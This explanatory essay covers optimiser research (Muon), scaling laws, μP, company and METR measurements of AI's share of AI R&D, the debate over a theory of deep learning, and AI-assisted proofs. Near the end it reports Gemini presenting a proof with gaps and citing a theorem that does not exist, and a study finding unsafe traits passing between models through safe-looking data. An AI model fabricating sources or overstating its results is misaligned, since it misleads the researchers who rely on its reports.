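These accounts are compatible, and nobody has shown how much each contributes. Companies trained a generation of large language models with Adam while researchers were still working out why the alternative was worse.

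### Muon

There is a better case that Muon, the optimiser that several of the searches in the previous section were meant to improve, came from theory. In 2024 Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse measured the size of a change to a layer's weights by the largest effect it could have on the layer's output, for inputs of a given size. If this measure is used to limit the size of a step, the step that lowers the loss fastest has equal strength in every direction.

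Computing such a step exactly is slow, so Keller Jordan and collaborators, who developed Muon later that year, used a repeated approximation. In the textbook version, each strength s becomes 1.5s − 0.5s³. Repeating this takes 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then almost 1, but five repetitions take 0.01 only to 0.076. By numerical search, Jordan found a different formula, 3.4445s − 4.775s³ + 2.0315s⁵, which takes 0.01 to 0.70 in five repetitions. In theory, each strength should become exactly 1. Jordan's formula never settles there, but tests showed that strengths anywhere around 1 did not worsen the loss.

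Muon proved itself in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time on eight GPUs. Jordan argued that contests are better evidence than most papers on new optimisers, whose authors have little incentive to tune the old optimiser well. In a contest, the method to beat is a rival's best effort. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a factor of about 31. By one classification of the records, techniques taken directly from papers and software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest, including Muon, 1.6. (The factors multiply.)

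A method that works on a small model may need changes to work on a large one. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI scaled Muon up in early 2025, its engineers had to add weight decay and adjust the size of the updates for matrices of different shapes. With these changes, Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss, according to their fitted scaling laws. The engineers then ran a medium-sized trial to prepare for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. In the trial, some of the scores that attention heads use to select tokens rose above 1,000, which can make training unstable. They added a rule that shrinks the relevant weights whenever a score exceeds 100, then trained the full model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden rise in loss.

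Other tests found a smaller advantage. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and its rivals with equal care, and found that optimisers like Muon trained models 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million parameters and 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Their models and tuning procedures differed from those in the tests that found a larger advantage.

### The theory that engineers use

Published training reports mention scaling laws far more often than theorems. Moonshot's engineers used scaling laws to choose the shape of Kimi K2, which divides many of its parameters into 384 blocks called experts and uses only eight of them for each token. Their fitted curves showed that adding experts lowered the loss even when the number in use stayed the same. They also tested doubling the number of attention heads from 64 to 128. This lowered the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2% but would have increased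 the computation needed to run the model on long texts by 83%, so they kept 64. For Qwen3, also released in 2025, Alibaba's engineers fitted scaling laws for the learning rate and the batch size.

Hyperparameter transfer, the practical product of the theory of wide networks, also appears in some reports. The Abu Dhabi team that built the Falcon-H1 models (2025) set their learning rates with μP, then tuned μP's multipliers by experiment. Meta reported that, when it built Llama 4, a method called MetaP let it transfer learning rates and starting weights across changes in width, depth, batch size and length of training. Meta published few details, so outsiders can't tell how much of the method it derived from theory and how much it found by experiment.

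Engineers who train language models still tend to think academic theory is of little use to them. This seems fair for most theorems about generalisation, which don't help anyone choose a setting. It is less fair to μP, because theorists found its rules first, and a short derivation takes less work than a long series of training runs. Still, an engineer could have found the same rules by measuring how the best learning rate shifts with width, or from a calculation as short as the one for two layers given earlier. Engineers mostly rely on measurement followed by extrapolation.

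### How much of the work AI does

AI systems now do much of this measuring and testing. Most of the figures for their share of the work come from the companies themselves and depend heavily on definitions.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This is the share of lines added to production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have estimated 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. A typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures quantity, not quality.

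The share of code written by AI is weak evidence of who made the decisions. At Google, AI writes over 75% of production code, but only 11.9% of proposed changes go through with little human interaction, according to Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026). Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* treats the share of merged code as a rough signal worth tracking, mainly because it is easier to measure than the overall speed-up.

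Anthropic later tried to measure AI's role in its research as well as its code. Its index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction, while at AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, and over 90% was at AL3 or above. None of the measured work reached AL5. Anthropic based these numbers on internal records such as Slack messages, and describes the index as a prototype.

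In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

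Both companies therefore describe the same division of labour, in which people choose the problems and agents do most of the work of solving them. Two of Anthropic's own tests show that the agents' abilities are uneven. In one, each new Claude model had to make a small training program run as fast as possible. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. To test judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked models what they would have done next. A separate model, which could see how each session turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's move 64% of the time. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had made a good move, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

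A paper from the research organisation RAND, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), found in October that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The limit to disclosed systems matters because outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release, as CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out.

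### Measuring the speed-up

None of these figures measures how much faster the models themselves improve. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic's report on its code did not separate AI's contribution from those of extra computing power, data and human research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, attempted this in November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, results from unreleased models, and staff for about 11 weeks.

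METR compared how fast Anthropic's models gained on an index of benchmark scores before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and attributed perhaps 80% of it to the use of AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's cautions that the index may exaggerate the improvement in general ability, because its tasks are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Staff guessed in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

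People still directed most of the work. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) stresses both the redactions and the timing, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR doesn't accept payment for such work, although companies give it access and free use of their models. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's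 founders, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

Later that month, OpenAI gave a model its first "High" rating for AI self-improvement, according to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026). The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework defined "High" as an effect comparable to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Building a full successor without people would be a much larger step.

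### Improvement by faster trial and error

Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. In the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, the computer scientist John Thickstun points out that for years people have used each generation of models to write code for the next. Self-improvement is well under way if the term covers this kind of help, but a stricter definition would require a system that designs its successor unaided, and no company has disclosed one.

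Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, calls it "nonsense" to expect AI systems to start producing better and better AI by themselves. He argues in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that such a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware, and test itself exhaustively in the real world. Companies have begun to use AI to improve training, the subject of METR's findings, and hardware. Huxiu reports that OpenAI credits AI with improving the power use, performance and area of chip designs by up to about 14%. People still direct this work, so Bentley's doubt about AI improving itself without human help remains untested.

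Self-improvement in the weaker sense is going ahead without a theory of learning. Anthropic describes most progress in AI as a routine in which "we scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again". It considers this exactly the kind of work Claude does well. The engineers who scaled up Muon worked the same way.

The companies' figures don't measure whether understanding is growing too. They group work by activity, such as writing code or analysing results, and by how much of it AI did. An optimiser derived from a theorem would look the same in these statistics as one found after a thousand failed guesses. A faster rise in benchmark scores could come from either kind of discovery, and one year of it is too short to tell whether each round of improvement makes the next one faster.

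The parts of the process that AI doesn't speed up may limit the overall gain. Suppose AI makes nine-tenths of the work on a new model ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The project then takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the original time, so it goes about five times faster. Even if AI did that nine-tenths instantly, the project would go only ten times faster. A large training run still takes weeks, even though agents can write the code for an experiment in minutes. Anthropic has found that people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, and OpenAI expects that compute may become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks shrink.

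## The dispute over whether a theory of deep learning is possible

Engineers and their agents can keep improving models by trial and error, but a theory could make many of the trials unnecessary. Researchers disagree about whether anyone will find one and how much it would cover. In April 2026, Simon and thirteen colleagues argued in detail for optimism.

### Learning mechanics

They call the expected theory "learning mechanics" because they see training as a kind of motion. The slopes of the loss push a network's weights through the space of possible settings, much as forces push an object. The theory should start from the exact rules of training and make numerical predictions that experiments can check. It should cover the training process, internal representations, final weights and performance in a single account.

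The theory Simon and colleagues have in mind would predict averages and leave out most details. They compare a theory that covers everything in a network to a map as large as the world, which would be of little use. They also prefer close predictions of what usually happens to guarantees about the worst case. They expect the theory to fail for some small or specially constructed networks, and accept this in exchange for a simple account of the others.

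Their case rests on five lines of evidence, each with a counterpart in physics.

| Evidence in deep learning | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|
| Simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly | The hydrogen atom |
| Limits such as infinite width | Treating a gas as infinitely many particles |
| Simple empirical laws, such as scaling laws | Kepler's laws |
| Rules that separate the effects of hyperparameters | Analysis of how behaviour changes with scale |
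| Similar behaviour in different networks | Similar behaviour in different materials near a critical point |

Physicists built successful theories with these tools, so Simon and colleagues infer that a theory of learning is on its way. Kepler is the easiest case for judging how far the analogy holds. Atanasov, one of the fourteen, points out in Europa Press' *Investigadores de Harvard tratan de desentrañar la caja negra de las IA* that Newton's law of gravity came from a scaling law for the planets. The derivation is short for circular orbits.

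1. A planet at distance r from the sun that takes time T to go round accelerates towards the sun at 4π²r/T².
2. Kepler found that T² is proportional to r³.
3. The acceleration is therefore proportional to r/r³, or 1/r².

Kepler's exponent was the same for every planet, so it pointed to a single law of force. The exponents of neural networks differ between datasets and depend on how researchers fit them, and researchers have proposed several conflicting theories to explain them. Finding a simple law also doesn't guarantee a quick explanation. Linguists have known Zipf's law of word frequencies for about ninety years and still disagree about its cause. The five lines of evidence give good reason to expect more pieces of theory, but less reason to expect them to fit together.

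### What theorists would have to solve

Simon and colleagues list ten open directions and expect to see them solved within a decade. Nobody could derive a design for a large network without substantial progress on at least five:

- a mathematical description of natural data;
- solvable models of deep networks that are nonlinear in both the data and the parameters;
- a way to calculate scaling exponents before training;
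- an account of what makes an optimiser good;
- an understanding of every hyperparameter, so that engineers can calculate or remove it.

The others include a formal definition of a feature and a way to measure how similar two networks are. These would probably help people who study trained networks more than people who design new ones.

Simon and colleagues have an idea for removing hyperparameters. They suggest that a real network may approximate an infinite one, just as a series of short steps approximates smooth motion. The one-weight machine from the first section shows this for the learning rate. Ten steps at a rate of 0.1 bring w to 1.303, a hundred steps at 0.01 bring it to 1.268, and infinitely many, infinitely small steps would bring it to 1.264. If width and depth worked the same way, an engineer could make the network as large as the budget allowed instead of searching for their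 best values.

This would work only if theorists knew which infinite network to approximate. As a network gets deeper, each layer's contribution has to shrink, or the signal grows without limit. Theorists can scale it by 1/depth or 1/√depth. Simon and colleagues report that the two choices lead transformers to qualitatively different solutions, and that it isn't yet clear which choice matters more.

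### Prediction and hindsight

*Quick Paper Review*, published on the forum LessWrong the same month, calls the paper a manifesto for one research programme. The reviewer finds the paper more convincing on whether there will be a theory than on whether that theory will be broad or useful. The reviewer says that learning mechanics has so far mostly explained facts that experimenters already knew. The reviewer considers μP the notable exception, but thinks people could have reached it without the theory.

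In the comments, the reviewer contrasts this with toy models of superposition. Their mathematics is much simpler, yet they led to sparse autoencoders, which are tools for separating the overlapping features in a network. At least one leading AI company uses a version of these tools in production.

Simon and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They argue that "local theories" of small parts of deep learning can help before anyone has a theory of the whole. Besides μP, they cite theoretically motivated optimisers, such as Muon, and a method based on the neural tangent kernel for tracing a model's outputs back to its training examples. They also cite scaling laws, but these are weaker support because researchers found them by measurement.

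Explaining a known fact can still be strong evidence for a theory if the theory can't be adjusted to fit it. Astronomers had known about an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years when Einstein calculated it from general relativity. Physicists were impressed because he had no free number to tune. By this standard, the scaling exponents that Cagnetta and colleagues calculated from two measured properties of text are much stronger evidence than a curve with five fitted numbers. The reviewer's complaint is therefore fair for much of the field, but not for work like this.

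Within days the reviewer partly agreed, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The reviewer had thought of μP as the achievement of one brilliant person, Greg Yang, but then found that Yang had built on earlier work, including research by a Google Brain team on how signals travel through a network before training.

Such work can predict a good size for a network's starting weights without any training runs. In a wide network with ReLU units, each layer multiplies the average squared signal by s/2, where s is the variance of the starting weights times the number of inputs to each unit. Over twenty layers, the average squared signal shrinks about a millionfold if s is 1 and grows about 3,300-fold if s is 3. It stays the same only if s is 2, so the starting weights should be sized to give that value.

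Another group of theorists had worked out how very wide two-layer networks learn features. Yang's framework covered both their case and the neural tangent kernel, and extended the analysis to deeper networks. The reviewer concluded that at least one tradition in deep learning theory had made cumulative progress and had produced predictions that came true in practice. But the reviewer still regards the stronger claim as "far from established". That claim would require a theory of why overparameterised networks generalise, why particular architectures work and which features a network learns.

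One reader asked whether singular learning theory had already explained generalisation. A supporter replied that it shows how a very large model can generalise, which is different from explaining why real ones do. Another reader doubted that the theory applies to overparameterised networks, because its main formula, n × loss + λ ln n, leaves out terms that are small only when n, the number of examples, is large enough. With 1,000 examples, a difference of 2 in λ between two solutions changes the total by about 14. If the omitted terms differ by 20 in the other direction, the formula favours the wrong solution. The supporter answered that physicists often use such approximations successfully, and that only experiments can show where they fail. No one offered a calculation or measurement that could settle the dispute.

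### Averages and individual networks

The review also objects that learning mechanics won't reveal which algorithm a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit a model. Simon and colleagues don't dispute this. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's behaviour and goals to psychology. They hope that learning mechanics will help mechanistic interpretability, for example by showing when researchers may assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in a network's internal space.

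How much the limitation matters depends on what the theory is for. A theory of averages might predict what share of Wang and Murfet's bracket networks learn to check the nesting instead of counting. An engineer could use that prediction to choose training data that make networks more likely to check the nesting, but an auditor needs to know which algorithm a particular trained network uses. Wolfram's irreducibility argument, if correct, is a problem only for the auditor. The reviewer is right that a theory of averages would not cover all of deep learning, although the paper's title might suggest that it would.

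### A theory of data

Some researchers think a theory of data is what's missing. One commenter on the review argued that the theory of training has become impressive but still explains little about the best language models, which suggests that the important complexity is in the data. As an example, the commenter said that writing Ruby code is clearly more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but researchers who had only a loss function for each task would have no principled way to work this out.

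The reviewer replied that theorists in 2016 also had sophisticated mathematics that didn't fit real networks, and that the random-label experiment had already shown that a theory of generalisation must refer to the data. The reviewer added that simple models had been more productive than sophisticated ones, and that if theories of learning have been of so little use, there is no obvious reason to expect more from a theory of data. The commenter had appealed to the no-free-lunch theorems, but the reviewer pointed out that under these theorems the learner's inductive bias is as necessary as the data.

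Simon and colleagues say that both theories are necessary and count both as part of learning mechanics. They suspect that a network's training depends on a small set of statistics of the data, and ask what these are. For the simplest machines, we know. If the model is wx and there are many examples, the slope of the average loss is

w × (average of x²) − (average of xy).

Gradient descent therefore depends on only two averages of the data. Two datasets with the same averages train the machine in exactly the same way, however different they are otherwise. If we change the model to wx + b, the averages of x and y matter too.

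This example supports the view that neither theory can replace the other, because the relevant statistics change with the model. It also shows how much is missing for language. Cagnetta and colleagues found two statistics that predict how fast a small model's loss falls with more data, but nobody knows which statistics determine the abilities a large model will acquire. Those who call for a theory of data are probably right that this is the larger gap.

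### AI as the author of the theory

Simon and colleagues also considered the objection that AI will develop a theory of deep learning before people do. They thought AI was unlikely to suddenly do this by itself, and expected breakthroughs to come from experts working with AI. The reviewer found this their weakest reply.

AI has since solved many open problems in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, reports that the company's agents reached the proposed solution in 88 hours. He also points to the earlier human research and the controversy that followed, and asks what counts as an AI discovery. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) reviewed papers with substantial AI involvement and found 717 entries for named open problems.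 It classed 510 as fully resolved, including 181 in which the conjecture was false. These counts don't give a success rate, because researchers are less likely to publish failed attempts.

One AI result in learning theory concerns an algorithm that Stefan Kaczmarz published in 1937. The algorithm solves a set of equations by taking one at a time and moving to the nearest point that satisfies it. For x + y = 4 and x = 1, it can start at (0, 0) and move to (2, 2), then (1, 2), (1.5, 2.5) and (1, 2.5), getting closer to the answer, (1, 3). If it picks equations at random, it is a form of stochastic gradient descent, which is gradient descent that uses small random samples of the data.

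Theorists knew that the average of all the points reaches an error of ε after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε. In practice people use the last point, and nobody had proved that it reaches that error as quickly. *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) describes how two AI models found the proof.

1. In an earlier project, people reduced the question to an inequality, and ChatGPT proved enough of it to give a weaker result. For a tenth of the error, this allowed about 22 times as many steps instead of 10. The inequality could hardly have given anything better, so the human part of the argument was the obstacle.
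2. Dereziński and Dong then gave the original question to two models. ChatGPT declined to answer after 93 minutes. Gemini announced a proof after several hours, but it had gaps, and when they asked for its source, Gemini cited a theorem that doesn't exist.
3. Gemini's attempt did contain a useful connection to another branch of mathematics. Dereziński and Dong summarised it for ChatGPT, which then proved the full result.

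Other papers report a similar division of labour. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Sellke and Yin, 2025) studies when more data is guaranteed to improve a standard statistical method. GPT-5.2 Pro derived all the results, though earlier researchers had posed the main question. In *Relatively Smart II* (2026), people supplied the questions and GPT-5.6 helped with proofs, but several of its suggestions had serious flaws. *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (2026) began with its human authors' suspicion that a loss calculated from a finite sample could have false minima that disappear with unlimited data. ChatGPT tested the idea numerically and then proposed a way to prove it.

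AI can also show that people are trying to prove something false. For *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026), the researchers asked Anthropic's Fable 5 to formalise a proof sketch, and the model found that the result, which they had believed, was false.

In most of these cases, people had already turned the question into an exact statement, but for a theory of deep learning, finding the right statement is a large part of the work. Suppose someone wants to prove that large networks generalise. The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a proof that covers all possible data. A theorem that covers only random inputs with labels from a simple rule may be provable but have little to do with text. A useful theorem needs an assumption about data that is strong enough for a proof and also true of real text, and a proof checker can't test the second condition. An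 experiment showed that the VC theorems, though correct, measure the wrong thing for large networks, and a better prover would not have revealed this.

In *VALG*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a system of agents for this kind of research. If a proof fails, the agents decide whether the fault is in one step, the structure of the proof or the statement itself. They may change the statement but must record how the new one relates to the original. Zhang and colleagues tried the system on nine parts of open problems from a 2026 conference on learning theory. In two cases it produced a theorem that fully addressed the original question. In the other seven, its theorems covered a special case or a restricted method, or needed an extra condition.

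Some papers suggest that AI can also help to find new questions. *A Complete Resolution of Forsythe's Conjecture for Restarted Conjugate Gradients* (2026) settles an old problem about an optimisation method, and reports that a discussion with GPT-5.6 led to a more concrete question, which pointed the way. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a system that proposes explanations of how AI models work and tests them by experiment. One of its findings was that unsafe traits can pass from one model to another through training data that looks safe. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) reports that AI agents devised a new theory of how people weigh several pieces of information. The theory's predictions held up in a study with new participants.

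None of these results settles any of the ten open directions, so the forecast by Simon and colleagues has held so far, though it looks less secure than it did in April. Deep learning is a good subject for AI systems that do research, because they can test a proposed law by training small networks and recording everything. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), which discusses an AI solution to a famous problem in geometry, one mathematician expects AI to solve more problems by "revealing unexpected connections". Simon and colleagues say that the existing solvable models lack a common framework, and theorists may need such connections to build one.

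Simon and colleagues also argue that people should keep working on theory because anyone who oversees AI systems will need an account of them that people can follow. A proof from an AI model can be correct but still hard to understand. After a burst of AI work settled the Komlós conjecture, a long-standing problem in combinatorics, Hollom (2026) gently explained one of the proofs to other mathematicians in *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly*. If AI finds a theory of learning, someone may have to explain it in the same way, and until then engineers could use its formulas without understanding why they work.
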